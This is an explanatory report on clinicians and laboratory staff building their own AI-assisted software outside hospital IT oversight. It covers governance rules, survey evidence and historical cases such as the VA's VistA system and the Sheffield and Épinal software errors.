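# Unsanctioned AI tools built by clinicians and laboratory staff

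## What are staff-built AI tools, and how do they end up outside IT oversight?

A staff-built tool is software that clinical or laboratory staff make themselves, rather than software the hospital buys from a vendor or has its IT department write. Until recently, making one took some programming skill. Now a doctor, nurse, medical physicist or laboratory scientist who has never written code can describe a tool to an AI model in plain English and may have a working version the same afternoon. Some of these tools go through the hospital's usual checks before anyone relies on them, but others go into use without the IT, security or patient-safety teams knowing they exist.

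Many of the published examples are modest. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page for eye clinics that counts the weeks since a patient's last eye injection. Patients on a course of injections come back every 4 to 16 weeks, and clinicians need the count to choose the next interval, but few record systems calculate it. The page took under fifteen minutes to build and saves about 30 seconds per patient. Doctors have also made calculators for tapering prednisone, a steroid that patients often have to come off gradually, according to *The software we deserve* (Healthy Debate, 2025), an opinion piece that puts the cost of a prototype below 30 US dollars. In *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps* (2025), Blashki describes making most of the ten in two or three days each. They include a to-do list and a checklist for patients to complete before a visit,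 but also a platform that checks a general practitioner's management plan against guidelines, which is much closer to treatment. Ophthalmologists have developed a formula for planning laser eye surgery, based on data from 1,268 eyes, entirely by conversation with an AI model. This is closer still to treatment, and *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) puts it near the top of its risk scale.

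### Building software by describing it

The AI that writes the code is a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It has learned from large amounts of text to produce text or code in response to instructions. Ong and colleagues remind clinicians that such a model works by predicting probable text. Its code can therefore look right but be wrong, and a clinician without programming knowledge would struggle to spot the errors.

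Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted all of the model's changes without reading them, pasted error messages back in without comment, and thought the method good enough for throwaway weekend projects. The programmer Simon Willison keeps to that strict meaning. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025), he writes that a person who reviews the model's code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to others is doing ordinary software development, even if the model wrote all of it. Ong and colleagues use the term more loosely, for anything from complete reliance on the model to careful collaboration with it. So a clinician who calls a tool "vibe-coded" may or may not have read the code.

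For a hospital, the strict meaning of vibe coding is more useful because it identifies the tools that nobody understands. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi call this "comprehension abdication": the person who puts the tool into use cannot explain it, foresee how it will fail, or reliably change it. All engineers depend on some code they have not read, such as the operating system, but in vibe coding the unread code is the tool itself. Blashki admits, "I don't fully understand the code under the hood."

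Ong and colleagues distinguish three ways of building:

- **A chatbot and copied code.** The clinician asks a general chatbot for a program, copies the answer into an editor on their own computer, runs it, and goes back to the chatbot when it breaks. This is fiddly, and all the checking falls to the user.
- **A browser-based platform.** Services such as Lovable and Replit put the conversation, the code and the running application in one browser window. They can also set up the database and host the result online. Beginners find this easiest. The code then lives on the platform company's systems.
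- **A coding agent.** This is a language model that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little supervision; Claude Code is one. The user sets goals and the agent does the rest. Ong and colleagues think agents work best for experienced developers, and advise considering a sealed-off environment in case an agent does something unintended.

The boundaries are already blurred. Blashki, for example, used an agent inside Replit's browser platform. The choice still affects who can find the tool later. A program on a ward computer is at least on a machine the hospital manages, whereas an application on a platform's servers may never appear in an inventory of the hospital's equipment.

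### Two roles for AI, and three example tools

AI can be involved in a staff-built tool in two ways. A model may write the code for an ordinary program that then runs without any AI, like the eye-clinic calculator, which always gives the same number of weeks for the same two dates. Or a model may run inside the finished tool and generate new output each time somebody uses it. Many tools involve both. Three invented examples show why the difference matters for anyone who has to check such a tool.

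Tool A drafts discharge letters. A junior doctor asks a chatbot to write a script (a short program) and copies it onto a ward computer. At the end of a patient's stay, the script sends the patient's notes over the internet to a language model run by an outside company. The model drafts a letter to the patient's family doctor, which the junior doctor corrects and signs. A programmer could read the whole script in a few minutes and still not know whether the next letter will leave out a drug, because the model writes the letter. The company may also replace the model with a newer version without any change to the script.

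Tool B works out drug doses for patients whose kidneys are failing. A specialist nurse has a coding agent write it. The user types in the patient's age, sex, weight and creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly), and the program estimates kidney function by a standard formula and shows the matching dose. The program contains no AI model and needs no internet connection. Anyone who knows the formula can check the answers by hand. But if the agent has set a threshold wrongly, every patient it misclassifies gets the wrong dose, and nothing on the screen shows the error.

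Tool C flags blood samples as possible blood cancer. A laboratory scientist uses a coding agent to train a classifier, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups. The examples are several thousand old blood counts and the diagnoses that followed. The classifier runs on every new sample, and a specialist with a microscope examines the flagged samples first. It is not a language model and can run on the laboratory's own computer, so no data has to leave the building. Even if its code has no errors, the classifier could still miss cancers, and somebody has to test it on samples with known diagnoses to find out how many.

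### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Any of the three could be in use with the hospital's full approval. A tool used without the IT function's knowledge or approval is shadow IT. *Shadow IT*, guidance published in 2023 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies the term to "unknown assets that are used within an organisation for business purposes", including both cloud services and devices. The NCSC regards malice as rare. Staff normally turn to shadow IT because the approved tools do not do the job, because the process for requesting something better is slow or missing, or because they do not realise there is a risk. New Zealand's NCSC also cites slow approval as a reason. But the hospital cannot tell whether a given unknown tool is harmless or dangerous.

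Shadow AI is the AI part of shadow IT. In September 2026 the NCSC said it will probably persist because staff adopt new services faster than their employers can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The term covers both using AI tools and building them, but research has mostly looked at use. Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, define shadow AI as the use of unauthorised AI tools by medical professionals, and the physicians they surveyed described asking chatbots for a second opinion on a rare case or for help with documentation. Building, unlike these chats, leaves behind software that other people can later run on other patients. A survey of chatbot use therefore cannot show how many wards have a tool like Tool B. Figures on building are scarcer, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern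 the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, reports a survey of 151 leaders in which 70% had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT's knowledge.

The US legal term for medical records and other health information that identifies an individual is "protected health information" (PHI), according to *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, a page from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HIPAA is the 1996 law behind the rule. The notes that Tool A sends out are PHI. A creatinine value that a nurse types into Tool B without a name or record number probably is not, but it would be if someone added a box for the record number.

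### What a hospital's software review checks

Hospitals control their software through IT governance, which consists of reviews, approvals, inventories and named responsibilities. In England, the standard form for reviews is NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, revised in February 2026. It covers five areas, and NHS England suggests a senior officer to be responsible for each. A chief clinical information officer or a senior clinician might be responsible for clinical safety, meaning whether the software could harm a patient and what prevents it. The data protection officer is responsible for privacy, and the chief information security officer for defences against intruders. The other two areas are interoperability (whether the product can exchange data with other systems) and usability. Maintenance has no separate heading, but NHS England expects hospitals to record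 the version they assessed and to reassess it when an upgrade changes something.

These standards also apply to software that a hospital's own teams build. If the hospital checked the software against the standards during design and construction, it does not have to repeat the assessment at the end.

In the United States, much of the security and privacy review follows from HIPAA. According to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, a hospital must assess the risks to the electronic PHI it holds, restrict access to authorised people, and record activity in the systems that contain it. The hospital must also have a written contract with any outside company before that company handles such data on its behalf. Tool A would need such a contract before it produced its first letter, and a junior doctor with a personal chatbot account is unlikely to have arranged one. *The Responsible Use of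 AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, issued in 2025 by the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and CHAI, an industry coalition, recommends that hospitals oversee internally developed AI tools as well as purchased ones, and keep monitoring them once they are in use. The scheme is voluntary, and the Joint Commission has since turned it into a certification, as 24x7 reported in 2026.

The guidance does not clearly cover Tool B. It concerns tools that apply predictive or generative methods, and a dose calculator with no model inside is arguably not an AI tool, even though an AI wrote all its code. A hospital that asks staff to declare their "AI tools" could easily miss it. The ordinary software review would then have to catch it, but that review often starts with a purchase. NHS England, for instance, tells hospitals to request the completed form from the manufacturer when they acquire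 a product. Someone who builds a tool for less than 30 dollars raises no purchase order and signs no supplier contract, so the review may never start unless the builder asks for it.

### From personal helper to departmental dependency

A tool like this usually becomes part of a department's routine in small steps, without anyone deciding that it should. Tool B is an example.

At first, the nurse who built the Tool B calculator is its only user and tests it on made-up numbers. Ong and colleagues accept the builder's own testing as the main safeguard for a personal tool, provided that it involves no patient data and has no bearing on clinical decisions. Tool B stops meeting the second condition the first time the nurse acts on its answer for a real patient, so its review should have begun before then, even though the nurse had not yet shared it. It is not always easy to tell whether a tool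 meets that condition. Ong and colleagues class their own eye-clinic calculator as personal, although its answer is used in timing the next injection. The calculation is simple, and somebody checked the code and the results by hand.

Colleagues then want the tool, so the nurse emails the file to four of them, who pass it on. The new users do not know how the tool was made or what testing it had, and corrections to the nurse's copy do not reach theirs. The hospital should know about even a harmless tool, such as a rota planner, by this point at the latest. Ong and colleagues ask for a second person to review the logic, a named person to maintain the tool, and someone to notify the IT or information governance team.

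The tool next takes in real patient data. Typing in creatinine values is tedious, so someone asks the coding agent, in one sentence, to fetch them from the patient record and save each result beside the record number. The tool now holds PHI, with all the duties that follow, and Ong and colleagues would want formal validation (evidence that it performs well enough for its purpose) and an institutional review before anyone uses it on the ward. Tool A skips the earlier steps because it sends out real notes on its first day.

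Finally the nurse takes a job elsewhere, and the ward goes on using the calculator. When the dosing advice for a drug changes, nobody knows where the old figure is in the code. If the nurse built the tool on a browser-based platform, it might well still be running from the nurse's personal account. Access can last long after its owner leaves, as it did in an Ontario incident retold in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026). In September 2024 an AI note-taker joined an online meeting of liver specialists through the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there. The note-taker was not built by staff, but a staff-built tool can also stay connected after its owner leaves if nobody switches off its access.

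No one knows how often tools follow this whole path. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi call for a census to replace the scattered case reports now available. Tools can also grow this way openly. A team at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London used Lovable to make an eyedrop calendar for patients recovering from cataract surgery. It began as an entry in a hospital innovation contest and is now moving toward use by patients. Ong and colleagues report that the information governance review will come before the pilot.

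The usual remedy for the last step is to name an owner. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi require one at every level of risk, and they also want the owner to be able to explain the code. If the nurse never read what the agent wrote, nobody on the ward understood the calculator even while the nurse still worked there.

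## How common are they, and why do clinicians build them?

Nobody appears to have counted the clinicians and laboratory staff who build their own tools. Surveys of healthcare workers cover AI use, and the few surveys about building tools polled managers. Most of the figures also come from US companies with products to sell. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI*, a report on unauthorised AI in hospitals, ends by promoting the company's own AI reference tool for clinicians. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) covers a survey by Imprivata, which sells software that controls who can log in to which system. Paubox sells encrypted email and advertises it in its survey report, *The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (2026). The American Medical Association (AMA), a doctors' organisation, published the remaining large survey, *Physician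 AI sentiment report* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Main result | Use or building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA, January–February 2026 | Nearly 1,700 US physicians | Which of 17 AI uses they "currently incorporate" into their practice | 81% had at least one | Use, approved or not |
| Wolters Kluwer, December 2025 | 256 US care providers and 262 administrators | Unapproved AI tools at work | 40% had encountered one without using it; 17% had used one | Use |
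| Paubox, 2025 | 150 US IT and compliance leaders | Staff use of AI in email | 95% said staff already did this | Use |
| Imprivata, published September 2026 | 250 US leaders responsible for login security or AI strategy | AI tools or agents that go live without formal IT approval | 72% said this happens at least occasionally | Both, not separated |
| Paubox, July 2026 | 151 leaders at organisations that already use AI coding assistants | Which groups of staff build with the assistants | 38% named clinical staff | Building, mostly approved |
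| Paubox, as Pogorelec reported in November 2026 | 151 healthcare leaders | AI-built tools that handle patient data without IT or security knowing | 70% had found one | Unapproved building, by any staff |

### Surveys of use

The AMA's 81% shows how common AI has become in medicine. Physicians reported an average of 2.3 uses each, up from 1.1 in 2023, most commonly for documentation and summarising research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*. The survey question does not separate approved tools from unapproved ones, so a doctor who dictates to a note-taking system the hospital bought counts the same as one who pastes notes into a personal chatbot account.

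Wolters Kluwer asked about approval, and 15% of providers and 19% of administrators admitted to using an unapproved tool. According to a press release (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), one in ten had used such a tool for direct patient care. If that means a tenth of all respondents, it is more than half of those who had used an unapproved tool. Younger staff are not obviously the main users, since only 14% of providers with less than five years' experience had used one, according to a companion article, Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026).

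The true share could well be higher than 17%, since staff have reasons not to admit breaking a rule. Some may not know the rule, as about a fifth of providers did not agree that their employer communicated its AI policies clearly. The question probably also misses many staff-built tools. Wolters Kluwer writes about "AI-powered tools and chatbots", so the nurse who made Tool B, the dose calculator with no AI in it, could truthfully answer no.

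In the 2025 Paubox survey, 95% of respondents said staff were using AI in email, and 25% said their organisation had not approved any AI use. These groups must overlap, so staff in at least a fifth of the organisations were using unapproved AI.

Imprivata's 72% is the share of organisations where AI is deployed without approval "at least occasionally", a qualifier that both TechTarget's headline and *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) leave out. Brinsa points out that the figure does not mean 72% of AI deployments lack approval. It also does not show who was responsible, since a vendor's scheduling agent that a manager switched on without asking would count the same as a nurse's own script. Brinsa gives the figure less weight because Imprivata's report includes no response rate, questionnaire or account of how the company found its respondents.

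In the Imprivata survey, 73% of leaders reported unapproved deployment where a chief AI officer ran AI strategy, compared with 54% under a chief information officer and 44% under a chief information security officer. Imprivata suggests that dedicated AI leaders may find more of what was already there. If so, survey answers depend partly on how hard someone has looked, and a hospital that reports no unapproved tools may not have searched for them.

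### Surveys of building

Paubox's 38% is the closest figure to a count of clinical builders. Given Paubox's margin of error, it could be anywhere from 30% to 46%. In the same survey, 84% of leaders named IT staff as builders, 58% named developers or engineers, and 53% named operations or administrative staff.

The figure is a share of organisations, though, so it doesn't measure what share of clinicians build tools. A hospital with one nurse who builds them counts the same as a hospital with fifty. Every organisation in the sample already used coding assistants, so the share among all hospitals is presumably lower. Laboratory staff have no category of their own.

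Most of this tool-building also has official backing. Of the 151 leaders, 88% described their organisation's adoption of coding assistants as formal, and Paubox says its survey covers building that is "formal and sanctioned". The 70% in Pogorelec's article, however, refers to tools built without IT's knowledge. It seems to come from the same 151 people, but it covers tools made by anyone, including billing staff and perhaps IT workers who told no one. Multiplying 38% by 70% would therefore not give the share of hospitals with a hidden tool made by a clinician.

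The leaders' other answers help explain how tools stay hidden. Nearly nine in ten said their security or compliance teams at least usually check AI-written code that handles patient data before release. This is consistent with seven in ten finding an unreviewed tool, because reviewers see only the code that someone submits. Only half had a written policy in force on coding assistants.

A better estimate would have to come from clinicians themselves, or from hospitals that look for these tools. Paubox recommends asking every department head which tools the team has built or changed with AI in the past twelve months. That question would cover even Tool B. No hospital system seems to have published the answers to such a question. None of the surveys in the table measures how many patients staff-built tools have affected, how long the tools stay in use, or whether they have done more good than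 harm.

### Physicians in Sweden

The most informative independent evidence is a study of Swedish physicians by Petersson, Holmén and colleagues, who came upon their subject by accident. Between December 2023 and January 2024, a polling company invited 557 physicians from its standing panel to complete an online survey for about US$148, and 357 (64%) did so. Only physicians who already used AI at work could take part, so the study cannot show how common unapproved use is.

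The survey had four open questions: how AI had changed the physician's work, which AI functions would make it easier, what had influenced the decision to use AI or not, and what the main obstacles were to bringing AI into healthcare. None asked about unapproved tools. But as the researchers sorted the answers by theme, they noticed physicians describing tools that no employer had bought and that had no certification as medical devices. Most often this was ChatGPT, on a private account and a private device. The researchers then started the analysis again with unapproved AI as its subject, and arrived at four purposes:

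- **Clinical work and decision-making.** One physician entered a patient's history, findings and test results, without identifying details, and asked for possible diagnoses.
- **Administrative work.** Another had ChatGPT turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could follow.
- **Research and professional development.** Physicians used AI to keep up with the literature in their field.
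- **Technological interest and curiosity.** Some wanted to see what the technology could do.

Under the heading of curiosity, Petersson and colleagues report that "several physicians had programmed their own tools", but they give no number. One had done it "mostly via ChatGPT" and used the results to get information quickly before making a decision. The study is good evidence that physicians were already building their own tools by early 2024. It is a poor guide to how many do so now, because building was much harder for a beginner then, a year before anyone used the term "vibe coding".

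Petersson and colleagues conclude that physicians use unapproved AI mainly to make up for approved tools that their employers lack. Physicians' answers give this some support, since they wanted an overview of each patient's medication, reminders about tests and annual visits, and help choosing a treatment when many variables matter. However, in a table that separates the study's own findings from those of earlier literature, curiosity is the only reason for use that comes from the study itself. Slow approval and the lack of an official AI strategy come from earlier work. The conclusion is therefore a reasonable interpretation, but the researchers did not ask physicians about it directly.

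### Two published examples

More of Paubox's respondents reported building patient-facing forms or portals (55%) and chatbots (53%) than internal scripts (46%), and 48% had built connections to the patient record. These figures again cover all builders, including IT departments. Two builders have described their own projects in enough detail to show what one person can now do.

Meyer, a computational biologist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, made a web application for proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. A laboratory measures thousands of proteins in each sample and then needs software to find which ones differ between, say, treated and untreated cells. As Meyer (2025), in *Rapid Development of Omics Data Analysis Applications through Vibe Coding*, explains, the work took four prompts on the Replit platform:

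1. A long first prompt described the layout of the data and listed the features wanted. These included a way to fill in missing values, a choice of two statistical tests, a correction for testing many proteins at once, and interactive charts.
2. The prototype showed an error, so Meyer described it and asked the AI to investigate.
3. Meyer asked for an option to drop samples with unusually few proteins.
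4. The last prompt improved the charts for publication.

The whole job took less than ten minutes and cost $1.96. The AI wrote all of the code, about 1,400 lines. Meyer then ran the application on two datasets from earlier publications by the same laboratory. In one, seven samples contained far fewer proteins than the rest, and the original analysts had removed them by hand. With the new filter removing them instead, the application closely reproduced the published results. It also recreated a chart from the other dataset almost exactly.

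This is impressive but a poor guide to what a beginner could achieve, because Meyer knew which statistical correction to ask for and already had the right answers to compare against. Meyer also warns that the process lacks ordinary safeguards such as code review, and does not offer the application as a replacement for established proteomics software. Julian (2026), in *Vibe-Reporting Comes to Omics?*, was also impressed but objected to calling the application a "platform".

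The other example, Sokrates AI, was used with patients. *Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* (Nassehi, 2026) describes it as a chatbot that asks patients about their problem before they see the doctor. Nassehi, a physician in Norwegian general practice with no formal training in software engineering, built almost all of it by describing it to AI coding tools. Like Tool A, the chatbot itself uses a language model. Nassehi put it on a server that complied with the GDPR, the European data protection law, and used it informally with about 20 patients over one month in autumn 2025.

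The tool was most useful for online consultations in which doctor and patient write to each other at different times, and for patients who disclosed psychosocial concerns. But Nassehi gave it up because fitting it into the practice took too much effort and simpler alternatives were good enough for routine use. Nassehi also came to doubt that language models are suitable for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), but presents this only as a hypothesis, and data from 20 patients with no comparison group could hardly support a stronger claim.

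Both builders chose to publish. Someone hiding a tool from the IT department is unlikely to write a paper about it, so the published cases probably make staff-built tools look more careful than they are on average.

### Why clinicians build

Surveys have asked why people use unapproved AI, but the reasons for building it have to come mostly from builders' own accounts. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, about half of those who had used an unapproved tool wanted to work faster, and a third said that approved tools were missing or lacked a function they needed. Curiosity was the reason for 26% of the providers and 10% of the administrators, which fits the Swedish answers. These percentages come from small numbers of people, since only about 38 providers had used an unapproved tool and 26% of that is about ten.

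Heavy workloads make a tool attractive to clinicians even if it removes only a small repeated chore. Wolters Kluwer cites an estimate by Porter and colleagues that a primary care physician would need 26.7 hours a day to provide all the care that guidelines recommend.

The motive most specific to building a tool is that nobody else will make it. Ong and colleagues describe a "long tail" of software needs in medicine, meaning many problems that are each too small or too local for a company to address. Work that brings in no direct payment is especially likely to lack software. Their example is the Moorfields eyedrop calendar. After cataract surgery, patients may have up to three kinds of drops, each on its own schedule and some in gradually falling doses. Studies with electronic monitors found that patients took about half their doses on average. Staff enter which eye had surgery, the date,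 and whether the patient has diabetes, and the tool produces a daily schedule of drops that the hospital can print in black and white.

Slow procurement matters too, although the evidence for it is less direct. Of Paubox's respondents, 85% called a shortage of engineers an important reason for using coding assistants, and 81% said the same of enabling non-developers to build. These are managers' reasons, but clinicians who request a tool would face the same delays. Paubox also quotes a figure of 74% for health systems whose AI plans have to wait for the company that supplies their patient records. A clinician can avoid that wait by building a separate tool, and almost any approval process will seem slow if the tool takes only fifteen minutes to make.

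### The case for letting clinicians build

Ong and colleagues make the fullest argument that clinician-led building is good for patients. Clinicians know where the work goes wrong, but until now most could neither program nor pay a programmer. Building a rough working version also reveals problems that a written request does not, such as a step that does not fit the order of work in a real clinic. A version that works is evidence that the idea deserves proper funding and professional developers, and little has been spent if it fails. Ong and colleagues compare clinician-led building to the arrival of personal computers, when people made their own spreadsheets for problems that no software company had considered.

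Sokrates AI is a fair example of a failed tool that was easy to abandon. Nassehi learned within a month that the chatbot did not suit routine work, whereas a practice that had bought a similar product might have been tied to a contract. But the tool was easy to abandon partly because the experiment was informal, even though it involved patients.

There is still little evidence that these tools benefit patients. The eye-clinic calculator would save about 20 minutes in a clinic of forty patients. The eyedrop calendar team has collected patients' opinions and plans to measure whether patients take more of their drops. Neither project has yet shown that patients do better. Ong and colleagues also acknowledge that the people making the argument are early adopters describing their own tools.

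Even if the argument is right, it supports building tools but not hiding them. Clinicians would still know the ward, and their tools would still be cheap and quick to prototype, if the hospital knew about them. Staying silent mainly saves the clinician time. Petersson and colleagues argue that unapproved AI persists because the physician benefits immediately, while much of the legal and security risk builds up slowly and falls on the hospital.

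## What happened with staff-built hospital software before language models?

Hospital staff made their own software long before AI could write it for them. They kept schedules in spreadsheets, wrote laboratory programs and, in one case, built the record system for a national hospital network. Some of these tools ran for decades, long enough to reveal the effects of unnoticed errors and of every hospital adapting its own copy, while AI-built tools are still too new to reveal such effects.

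### Spreadsheets and messaging apps

Hospital shadow IT commonly consists of Word and Excel files. In interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, two physicians, four support staff and a medical administrator admitted to using Word or Excel alongside the official patient record, or in place of it. One physician kept a summary in Word after having to open and close three to five new notes per patient per day and remember what each contained. The record system could not plan intakes, so intake planners kept their whole schedule in Excel, which let them book patients months ahead. Some colleagues used office files because they found the record system's letters ugly.

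*The Paradoxes of Digital Tools in Hospitals*, another interview study, describes staff who also looked for or developed their own tools where the official ones left gaps, and kept fairly quiet about it. Interviews like these show why people build tools, but not how many people do or how often the resulting files contain errors.

*The use of communication applications in orthopaedics*, a review of earlier studies, reports that orthopaedic clinicians kept discussing patients in consumer messaging apps although they knew the confidentiality risks and had no formal approval. The reviewers suggest that the system is more at fault than the individuals, since the apps meet a real need. Clinicians didn't build these apps, but hospital staff would probably also keep using spreadsheets they had built themselves if the hospital banned them without providing a replacement.

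### How VistA began

VistA, the patient record system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is a far larger example. The VA runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. *The History of the Hardhats* is an insider's account of VistA's origins by Timson, who wrote a central part of the system. Timson is openly partisan and refers to the VA's central computing department throughout as "The Enemy", a colleague's nickname for it.

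In late 1977 two officials, Ted O'Neill and Marty Johnson, joined a small office in the VA's medical department. They wanted to bring MUMPS, a programming language named after Massachusetts General Hospital, to VA hospitals nationwide. They looked for staff who were already writing programs and found them working on a clinical psychology system in Salt Lake City, a nutrition program for diabetics in Kentucky and a nuclear medicine project in Albany. Their office also helped hire MUMPS experts, including Timson, who in June 1978 began writing FileMan, a set of routines for entering and looking up data that all the projects could share.

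The central computing department had hundreds of times the office's staff and budget. It planned to serve the VA's 170 or so hospitals and clinics from regional mainframes, and it saw programming in individual hospitals as an uncoordinated waste of money. By early 1979 the office was effectively gone and several programmers faced dismissal. In Columbia, Missouri, one of them came back from lunch to find the project's new computer unplugged and partly packed in a crate.

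Most of the programmers kept their jobs because they were on the staff of individual hospitals, where headquarters had no direct authority over them. They continued without approval for three years. They acquired many of their computers as "word processors", since an order for a computer would have alerted headquarters, and they carried disk packs between hospitals to share programs. When headquarters ordered several programs switched off, the physicians who relied on them rebelled. An association of VA physicians backed the programmers, who demonstrated their software to VA doctors at a conference in Washington in November 1981. On February 18, 1982, the head of the VA signed the order that made the work official.

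Programmers wrote most of the software, though clinicians defended it. Timson distinguishes the programmers from the clinicians and administrators who supported them and "pretty much kept their hands off the code". In testimony to the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, one of the lead architects recalled being a computer specialist hired by the VA in 1978. The group also committed to common design standards at a week-long meeting that December, more than three years before anyone approved its work. VistA is therefore good evidence of what skilled programmers can do inside hospitals, but much weaker evidence about clinicians who cannot program.

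### What official adoption added

The system won approval years before it was properly checked. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied it in the mid-1980s and interviewed 252 users at 13 sites. *Hospital ADP Systems* (GAO, 1987) reported that most were satisfied. Staff said quicker access to laboratory results had led to earlier diagnoses, and they liked being able to adapt the software to local needs.

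The auditors were less satisfied with how the VA produced the software. One development centre had released the same package 22 times, largely to correct problems that testing had missed. Only two of the six centres tracked faults. When the admissions module gave wrong patient counts, the responsible centre corrected it for the hospitals that had complained instead of issuing one correction to all hospitals. At several hospitals, clerks and ward secretaries could change a veteran's eligibility for care, and the record would still show the eligibility as "verified".

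GAO blamed weak central control. The VA had made one office responsible for the system, but that office could not give orders to the centres writing the software. The VA gave it that authority in February 1987, five years after adopting the system. The VA told GAO that a second centre now verified each package before release, and that no new module could be released without adequate documentation.

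Later rules dealt with local changes. Under VA's *M Programming SAC* (2023), the VA's programming standards apply to all VistA applications, but a committee can exempt one version of an application from one section for a limited time. VA's *Modifications to Standardized National Software* requires a hospital that wants to alter the national software to request approval and to certify its compliance every year. Older guidance on Hardhats, a website for VistA developers, shows that a hospital could mark its own additions by putting a "Z" after the package's prefix, so that anyone reading the list could see which parts were local. For example, a local option called LOG in the package PSIV became PSIVZLOG. A hospital that altered the national data definitions had to maintain the alterations itself whenever a new version arrived.

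The VA also sorts software by whether it is supported nationally (Class I), regionally (Class II) or locally (Class III). This allows local tools while making it clear who has to fix them. When a ward inherits Tool B, the kidney dose calculator, from a nurse who has left, it isn't clear who has to fix it.

### What it cost

The freedom to change VistA locally made it popular but also hard to maintain. The Hospitalist reported that its clinical interface scored highest for user satisfaction in a 2014 survey of more than 18,500 physicians. In *Electronic Health Records*, Harris (2019) testified to Congress for GAO that VistA had about 130 versions, no two identical, each with more than 27,400 routines. The VA had no complete description of the system, which officials attributed to more than 30 years of decentralised development. The VA counted about $2.3 billion in VistA costs for 2015 to 2017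 but could show that its figures were reliable for only about $1 billion of that. MUMPS programmers were also becoming scarce. U.S. Medicine's *GAO Suggests VistA Will Be Around for Next Decade* reported that a congresswoman at a 2019 hearing called VistA a "guerilla IT project" that had sprawled.

In 2017 the VA decided to buy a commercial system. By April 2023 the replacement had cost $16 billion, against an original estimate of $10 billion, and was running at five of 171 sites. Thousands of doctors' orders had gone missing in it, according to RAND's *The Problems Facing VA Modernization Are Bigger Than Its Software Systems* (2023). Some of the expense and danger evidently comes with any record system of this size, whoever writes it, so buying a commercial one from the start would not have avoided all of it.

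VistA is also famous because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to the average local project. Rew (2026) makes a similar case for the patient record that University Hospital Southampton in England developed in-house at "very modest cost", but this is also a favourable account of a system that survived. Two much smaller programs provide better evidence about failures.

### Sheffield: a date error in prenatal screening

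The immunology department at Sheffield's Northern General Hospital used a program written in-house in 1988 to estimate a pregnant woman's chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Chozos's *Error handling in NHS screening programmes* reconstructs what went wrong from the official inquiry's report. The program started with the risk for the mother's age and adjusted it using the levels of certain substances in her blood. Women whose risk was above a cut-off could then have amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus that gives a definite answer but causes a miscarriage in about one case in 200.

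On January 1, 2000, the change of year caused the program to miscalculate. In The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, the hospital's acting chief executive attributed the fault to how the program handled the mother's age. Until late May, the laboratory reported 158 high-risk pregnancies as low-risk. According to Chozos, two of the women later had a baby with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, a news report on the same inquiry, put the number of such births at four.

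In mid-January a senior nurse at another hospital phoned the laboratory to say that too few high-risk results were coming back. The nurse then found a low-risk result for an older woman who should have counted as high-risk on age alone. A laboratory scientist asked the colleague who had tested the program for the date change, and the colleague said everything was fine. The scientist did not record the nurse's warning in the log for abnormal results kept beside the phone.

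A midwife at a third hospital later raised the same concern in several phone calls and then in a letter. By mid-May nobody had carried out an audit requested in April. The laboratory discovered the problem almost by accident, after antenatal staff asked it to correct two wrong dates of birth. When the scientist entered the new dates, the calculated risks stayed the same. The laboratory then contacted one of the program's original authors, who found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

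It therefore took almost all of the five months to recognise that there was a fault. This was harder because no other British hospital used the software for this purpose, so nobody elsewhere could report the same problem.

### Épinal: a missing term in a radiation dose

The best known of several radiotherapy accidents at the hospital in Épinal, in eastern France, involved planning software that the hospital had not written itself. In 2004 and 2005, the hospital gave 24 men with prostate cancer 20 to 30% too much radiation. In *Résumé du rapport ASN n° 2006 ENSTR 019*, the summary of the official inquiry, Wack, Lalande and Seligman (2007) traced the overdoses to a change of technique. Staff did not always change the software's settings to match, their training was poor, and the hospital had dropped two checks that could have caught the error.

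The department had written an earlier program, which gave smaller overdoses to far more people. *Radiothérapie* (Bourguignon, 2009), a presentation by a commissioner of the French nuclear safety regulator, describes the error. In 1987 the department began to set the dose at the centre of the tumour instead of at the skin. This required a change to the formula, but the program left out an inverse-square term, which accounts for radiation from a small source weakening with the square of the distance. In an invented example, a point 103 cm from the source receives (100/103)², or about 94%, of what a point at 100 cm receives, before counting what the body absorbs.

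The size of the overdose depended on the X-ray energy. About 3,600 patients received 5.5% too much, another 1,100 received 3% too much, and 312 received 7.1% too much. Good practice keeps the delivered dose within 5% of the prescribed one, according to *Synthèse de l’expertise d’évaluation des pratiques de radiothérapie* (2007), a review by IRSN, France's radiation safety institute. The program put roughly 3,900 people outside that margin. The regulator, ASN, attributes two deaths to complications of these treatments. In a later history, ASN dates the problem from 1989 and calls it a wrong parameter setting, but agrees that the hospital designed and produced the software.

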